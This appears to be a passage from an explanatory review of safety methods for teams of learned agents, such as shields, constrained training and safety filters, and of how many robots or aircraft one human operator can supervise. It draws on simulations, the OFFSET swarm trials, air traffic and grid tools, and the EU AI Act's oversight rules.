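Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli solve this with contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the second aircraft's shield commits it to staying out, the first aircraft's shield can let the first aircraft in. A program checks each complete set of commitments in advance, and the learning process chooses among the sets that pass. In simulation, contracts improved the reward wherever ordinary separate shields were possible. In three of the six environments, the original safety rule allowed no ordinary separate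 shields. The proof only covers contract changes made between episodes, so an operator couldn't rely on it when swapping the two aircraft's roles in flight.

### What constrained training leaves open

Constrained training adds a limit on expected cost to the learning problem. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common method that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, as SMALL does with its language rules. The program raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

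Because the limit applies only on average, the best policy may still include violations. Suppose a direct route scores 10 points and averages 0.2 close passes per flight, while a detour scores 6 and has none. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy takes the direct route on half of its flights, averaging 8 points and exactly the 0.1 close passes allowed.

Constrained training does not need a model of how the agents move, whereas filters and shields generally do. However, in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rate its safety guarantees as sound in theory but not in practice. Engineers can use it to make dangerous actions rarer and still add a filter as a backup.

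### Two experiments with filtered teams

Xu and colleagues tested filters in simulated traffic, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. They deliberately used ten early-training policies that crashed often. They ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute each time. The table includes the best of the filters that look only one step ahead.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
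|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Full braking whenever an action is unsafe | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Central filter that looks ahead to a standstill | 0 | 1.21 | 7.4 |
| The same filter run by each vehicle | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The filters increased traffic flow because crashes had been keeping vehicles from their exits, so a policy that rarely crashes would benefit less. Making the filter more cautious, by letting the safety margin shrink by only 10% per step instead of 50%, reduced the flow from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second. In a separate comparison with 1,264 recorded human drivers, the filtered vehicles had no collisions and a 14% shorter median travel time, but their motion was about four times as jerky.

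Choi and colleagues simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area, running 25 episodes for each version of the policy. All versions appear to have flown with the filter on. The full method trains the policy with the filter and penalises an aircraft for approaching others when more than one is nearby. The near-collision rate is the percentage of recorded moments when aircraft were closer than the required distance.

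| Training | Travel time, 8 aircraft merging | Near-collisions | Travel time, 16 aircraft crossing | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| With the filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| With the filter and the penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

Training with the filter reduced the delay it caused but did not eliminate near-collisions. In the crossing scenario, the full method was much faster than a policy trained without the filter, but only marginally safer. Choi and colleagues also flew three real Crazyflie drones through shared waypoints. The full method took 13 seconds, while a policy trained without the filter took 25 because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint and that drone had to go round again. An operator who isn't used to the filter could lose time in the same way.

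### When no permitted action is left

Three aircraft may have no safe action together, even if any two of them could avoid a collision without the third. This can happen when one aircraft can avoid one neighbour only by turning left and the other only by turning right. Choi and colleagues show this in simulation. Their filter acts only on the most urgent neighbour and guarantees safety only for pairs, and they rely on training to keep several aircraft from getting close together.

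Some filters relax the limit, at a high penalty, so that the program can always return an answer, though that answer may break the limit. The one-step filters in Xu and colleagues' experiment had to relax the limit in 18% to 59% of steps, and every collision under those filters followed such a step.

The filter that predicts motion until the vehicles stop avoids the problem as long as they start from a state in which they can all stop safely. That works for cars and for drones that can hover. The simulated air taxis had to fly at 60 knots or more, and a firefighting aeroplane can't stop in the air either. The aeroplane would need a different fallback, such as a holding circle that no other aircraft may enter.

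### Deadlock

If the two drones have to swap starting points, both fly straight ahead, slow down and end up in a deadlock, almost motionless and about 1 m apart. The filter is working correctly, because the barrier condition covers only what Garg and colleagues call safety (nothing bad happens), not liveness (something good eventually happens).

Deadlock can also lead to collisions. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, a 2025 study of learned barrier functions, agents deadlocked under every barrier method in a long multi-vehicle simulation. They eventually drifted into situations outside those used to evaluate the filters, and collided. The remedy was to detect the deadlock and tell the agents to turn away from each other for 100 steps, with the filter still on. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) instead makes small changes to the robots' velocities.

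Another remedy is to treat the agents differently. Suppose the filter gives a change to the first drone's speed three times the weight of a change to the second's. When they are 1 m apart and the operator still wants both to advance at 2 m/s, the nearest permitted speeds are 1 m/s forward for the first and 1 m/s backward for the second. The second drone gives way, but it still has to move aside before the first can pass.

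Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, build preferences into the controller so that one robot begins to yield before the safety limit forces it to. They prove that this rules out deadlock under certain conditions for robots on straight corridors that cross at one point, and they tested their centralized controller in simulation. An operator can also end a deadlock by ordering one robot to move aside.

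### Late data and missing limits

A filter can fail if its information is wrong or late. Suppose the two drones' positions reach the filter one second late. For the first second, the filter still receives the starting distance of 3 m and allows a closing speed of 2 m/s, which leaves the drones 1 m apart. Over the next second, the reported distance falls from 3 m to 1 m and the permitted speed falls from 2 m/s to zero, but the drones close the remaining metre and collide.

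Designers can allow for known errors with a wider margin. If the reported distance can be wrong by half a metre, the filter should keep it above 1.5 m so that the true distance stays above 1 m. If the data is delayed, the margin has to cover the distance the drones could close during the delay. Wider margins leave less room to manoeuvre, which makes deadlock more likely. Xu and colleagues assume an exact model of the vehicles and data without delay, so their guarantee doesn't cover these errors. Choi and colleagues' real drones got their positions from a motion-capture system, which would not be available over a fire.

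The filter also cannot enforce a limit that nobody wrote down. Xu and colleagues' filter has no right-of-way rule, and their vehicles were more likely than not to enter the roundabout ahead of a circulating vehicle that was more than 1.4 seconds away. For human drivers, the threshold was 3.9 seconds. In one case, the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. Nobody crashed, but a human driver might not have braked in time. Similarly, a filter that keeps firefighting aircraft apart would not stop one from dropping water on a ground crew. Designers can add limits, but each new one can conflict with the others.

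### A policy that relies on its filter

In the two-drone example, the filter reduces orders of 2 m/s and 20 m/s per drone to the same 1 m/s. A policy that trains with the filter on gets the same result from both orders, so training doesn't teach it that the second is more dangerous. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated agents this way with a standard algorithm. When they removed the filter, there were collisions in 98% of episodes.

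Xu and colleagues address this by penalising the policy whenever the filter changes its action. After this further training, collisions without the filter fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%.

Gadipudi and colleagues train the policy on the corrected actions and on the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. Without a filter, their policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three agents and local sensing. A policy trained with three agents had collisions in 7% of episodes when they put 16 agents in a crowded crossing. They flew up to five real drones without a filter, and all the drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

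A policy that has learned to act safely can run without its safety filter only while it is in control. During a takeover, nothing would check the person's actions, and a later edit to the policy's weights could remove the safe behaviour. If people are going to intervene, engineers should keep the filter even when the policy rarely needs it.

### Which guarantees survive a person's orders?

A safety guarantee holds for any operator command if its proof assumes nothing about the proposed action. Xu and colleagues' proof makes no such assumption, so it covers a reckless takeover as well as a sensible order, provided that every vehicle runs the filter and the assumptions about starting positions, vehicles and data hold. Choi and colleagues' guarantee also holds for any command, but only for two aircraft at a time. None of these experiments included a human operator.

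Shields can also protect against a person's actions, but only if those actions pass through the shield. If an operator bypasses it and flies the second aircraft into the valley, the first aircraft's shield is relying on a commitment that no longer holds.

Constrained training limits the average cost only when the policy chooses the actions, so an operator who flies differently could have any number of close passes. Rostomyan and colleagues' proof that deadlock can't occur may also fail, because it depends partly on the robots' target speeds, which an operator could change.

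Designers also have to decide whether the operator can switch the filter off. There can be good reasons to, for example if an altitude limit stops an aircraft from climbing out of thick smoke. But the other aircraft's filters could then no longer rely on that aircraft to do its share to avoid them. The override could signal the other aircraft to switch to worst-case filters. They would need enough space to switch safely, so the signal would have to go out before the first aircraft's filter turns off.

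## How many agents can one person supervise?

Even with a safety filter on every aircraft, someone still has to notice a deadlock, decide which fire matters most and approve water drops. The usual estimate of how many agents one person can handle starts with two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how much attention it then needs. The number of agents, called the fan-out, is

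fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If an aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is five, because the operator can help four other aircraft during those 60 seconds. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003.

Fan-out also shows how much of a person's time each agent takes. In *Plan or not* (2014), which tested people working with a remote search-and-rescue robot, the fan-out was 1.66, so the robot took about 60% of a person's time. When the robot could plan for itself, the fan-out rose to 2.30, and the robot took about 43%. Other tasks allow more robots per person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, though the paper also reports tasks with no such plateau.

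### When several agents need help at once

A fan-out of five works only if the aircraft take turns perfectly, because five aircraft that each need 15 seconds of help fill the whole 75-second cycle. Real requests come at irregular times. The table shows what happens if the times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions) and the operator answers requests in order.

| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
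|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 97% | 49 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 76 seconds |

With five aircraft, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet an aircraft that needs help waits 19 seconds on average. At 50 metres per second, it flies more than 900 metres in that time.

A low average workload can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses tests of a single robot to estimate that ten robots would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't show how many alerts could occur at once or how long robots could wait for help, and proposes a queue in which only the robot awaiting help pauses. Pausing is more suitable for a robot at a workbench than for an aircraft.

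*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested how performance changed when one person guided robots through cluttered scenes, first one at a time and then four at once. With a five-minute limit per scene, guiding four at once cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and the success rate fell. Each robot had its own scene, so helping one could not create a problem for another.

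In a team, correcting one agent can create the need to correct another. If half of all corrections do this, each original problem leads to an average of two corrections (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Each problem then takes 30 seconds of the operator's time instead of 15, and the fan-out falls from five to three. Shared events make matters worse. If the wind shifts and all five aircraft need help at once, the last one waits a minute.

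### Two commanders and a hundred robots

The largest trials with real operators were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It tested swarms of small ground and flying robots in mock towns. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the last trial, at Fort Campbell, used more than 300 vehicles. These were split between two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, so no one person supervised them all.

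Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one commander on the Raytheon team could supervise a swarm of that size. The team's two commanders mostly took turns directing the swarm through a virtual reality headset. On the main test days, they had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, plus at least 30 simulated ones. A program estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It classified 377 of the 12,181 estimates (about 3%) as overload.

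This is encouraging, but both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years. Other people changed batteries and watched for hazards. One commander thought vision was the largest part of the job, but Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload because an eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they used an average from an existing model. The robots planned their own routes but ran predefined tactics, such as surveying a building, so the trial doesn't show whether one person could supervise a hundred robots with learned policies, which may fail in less familiar ways.

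One shift shows how much a commander's workload depends on vehicles getting in each other's way. While visitors watched, the commander launched as many of the 91 vehicles as possible at once, and many blocked one another. Commanders usually gave vehicles time to resolve this themselves, but this one intervened early to get the swarm moving. The program classified 16% of workload estimates as overload during the 35-minute visit, compared with 5% afterwards. Stress may also have raised the estimates, since the commander reported the highest stress of the trial.

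The opening plan for that shift contained eight tactics, each assigned to several vehicles, so the commander was managing something closer to eight groups than 91 individuals, at least until the blockages began.

### Too little advice and too much

More human input doesn't always improve a learned team. Arabneydi and colleagues tested this in a simulation where drones defend a restricted area against enemy drones. A handwritten rule sent each defending drone after the closest enemy, and a learned policy flew it. During training, programs standing in for human experts gave advice. The team won more often with advice 10% of the time than with none, and did better still at 20%, with less variation between training runs. With advice 100% of the time, the policy only imitated its adviser and did poorly in new situations. The experiment didn't test values between 20% and 100%, so the best amount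 could lie anywhere in that range.

A real person took part only after training. In one demonstration, two enemy drones acted as decoys while a third headed for the restricted area. On their own, the defenders chased the decoys, but they succeeded when a human operator helped. The handwritten rule was probably partly at fault, because a drone that always pursues the closest enemy is easy to distract.

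In another demonstration, 50 trained drones stopped 100 attackers. Arabneydi and colleagues say no human operator could do this in real time. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

An operator might approve each water drop but not each steering action, because there are too many steering actions for one person to review. If 20 aircraft each choose a steering action every five seconds and each review takes three seconds, reviewing them all would take twelve people. If each aircraft drops water every ten minutes and each review takes ten seconds, reviewing every drop would take a third of one person's time.

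### Air traffic, railways and power grids

Some of the best evidence about operators and learned multi-agent policies comes from Spanish air traffic management. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes a tool that prevents overcrowded airspace by delaying flights before take-off. Each flight is an agent, and a learned policy decides every ten simulated minutes whether to delay it further. Operational staff tried the tool for three days.

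The staff could accept or reject a proposed plan, but not accept part of it, because one plan could resolve overcrowding in several sectors at once. This reduces the number of decisions but makes each one harder to check. The staff found some explanations obscure and said the tool showed more detail than they would use during operations. They also thought it could eventually act with less human involvement, and said they already trust a delay program whose workings they can't see, because it solves the problem. The tool was evaluated through observation, questionnaires and discussion, which are better evidence of what staff thought than of how many bad plans they would catch.

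Operational use lags well behind such trials. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) states that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. In the study, instructors graded two experimental agents on exercises from a British training course for new controllers. One agent followed handwritten rules and the other searched for good routes, so neither had a learned policy.

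Power grid operators use an AI tool called GridOptions in a real control room. It suggests several ways to relieve overloaded lines and gives evidence for and against each, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. It finds these options by optimisation, not with a learned policy, and the operators remain in full control.

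The same researchers belong to AI4REALNET, a European project on grids, railways and air traffic. It has trained reinforcement learning agents for grids and railways in simulation. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the year to September 2025, reports that the project had defined 62 performance measures and written protocols for testing operators' workload and trust, but it gives no results from operators yet. Europe's Rail's *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026) found that operators generally saw the benefits of automatic train operation, but that trust and the division of workload were still problems. Automatic trains normally follow a calculated speed plan, which doesn't require a learned policy.

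### Automation bias and slow reactions

A person with enough time to check a machine may still fail to do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using the aid noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

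Experienced controllers can be more sceptical. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 air traffic controllers advice on keeping simulated aircraft apart, some of it from models trained on the controllers' own past decisions. Controllers accepted advice more readily when it resembled what they would have done. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that they were also reluctant to act on advice without inspecting it first.

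This scepticism protects against strange advice, but a controller's agreement with a program is weak evidence that the program is safe. A controller who tends to leave too little space between aircraft may approve a program that makes the same mistake and reject one that doesn't.

People can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) calls the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem and attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust. An operator who has watched five aircraft fly well for an hour may not know which one is low on water when an alarm sounds.

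Regaining that awareness takes time. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car after a non-urgent request, and they had only one vehicle to think about. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand an aircraft's situation before the usual 15 seconds of help, IT becomes 25 seconds and the fan-out falls from five to 3.4.

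### Alerts, priorities and groups

Operators don't have to watch every agent constantly if the agents ask for help, but agents can ask too often. *HARP*'s rule would trigger a request about once in eleven steps by chance alone. When emergencies are rare, most alerts can be false. For example, if an aircraft has one real emergency every 100 hours and one false alarm every 10 hours, ten out of eleven alerts are false, and operators may start to dismiss them.

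Agents may also fail to ask for help. The drones that chased the decoys were doing their assigned task, so a measure of their confidence might not have revealed the problem. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids in which the agent sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. An early warning gives the operator time to understand the situation, but it probably also means more false alarms.

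Ranking alerts by risk helps when several arrive together. Suppose four aircraft ask for help, each needing 15 seconds of the operator's time, and the last to ask will hit a ridge in 20 seconds. An operator who answers in order reaches that aircraft after 45 seconds, which is too late. If the display puts the most urgent alert first, the operator can save the aircraft. But if two aircraft are 20 seconds from a ridge, the operator can save only one of them, however the alerts are ranked, so the other needs an automatic response.

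The ranking is only as good as the risk score. For a separate tool that keeps aircraft apart in flight, Valle and colleagues calculate severity from how far inside the required separation two aircraft will come and how fast they are approaching each other. Like a safety filter, such a score misses any danger its designers left out.

Supervising aircraft in groups reduces the number of requests instead of reordering them. One 15-second order can redirect five aircraft, while separate orders would take 75 seconds. Adams and colleagues found that commanders worked harder when they picked particular vehicles for a tactic than when the system chose them. However, a group display can hide a failing aircraft, and a mistaken order affects the whole group, so operators need a way to single out one aircraft. For a firefighting team, group orders seem best for routine work, with ranked alerts for individual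 aircraft in trouble.

### When is it dangerous to stop the whole team?

If an operator can't tell which agent is at fault, the simplest response is to stop all of them. This works for warehouse robots that can brake and stand still, but less well for drones, because hovering drains the battery. The small drones in OFFSET could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

Recalling all the drones at once is itself risky. OFFSET's planners assigned drones to separate regions partly to reduce the risk of collisions on the way to and from the launch area. If an operator recalls 60 drones at once and one can land every 15 seconds, the last lands after 15 minutes, and its battery may be flat by then. A safer recall would bring back the drones with the least charge first and land some drones elsewhere.

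Aeroplanes would need a fallback like the holding circle described earlier. When ordered to stop, they could also cancel their water drops and move to separate altitudes until the operator has worked out what went wrong. Engineers have to design and test this fallback in advance, including for aircraft that are in a valley or low on fuel when the order arrives. The safety filter should stay on throughout. Cancelling the drops also has a drawback, because the fire keeps burning.

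Carvell and colleagues explain that trainee air traffic controllers learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and to give instructions that should maintain this separation even if no further instructions follow. An operator supervising a team of aircraft that follow learned policies could do the same, never leaving an aircraft on a course that depends on a later correction. The team would then be safer when the operator is busy with another aircraft or the radio fails.

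When operators switch off the agent controlling a power grid and take over, electricity is still flowing through a grid that the agent has rearranged. They may have to work out why the agent made those changes before they can safely make their own.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, and ignore or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, so a button that simply turned off an aeroplane's policy would not be enough.

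Under the Act, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no maximum number of agents per person, so an organisation would have to justify its own ratio.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Civil aircraft and trains are covered mainly by their own safety laws, which must take the Act's oversight rules into account when they are updated. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a swarm like OFFSET's.
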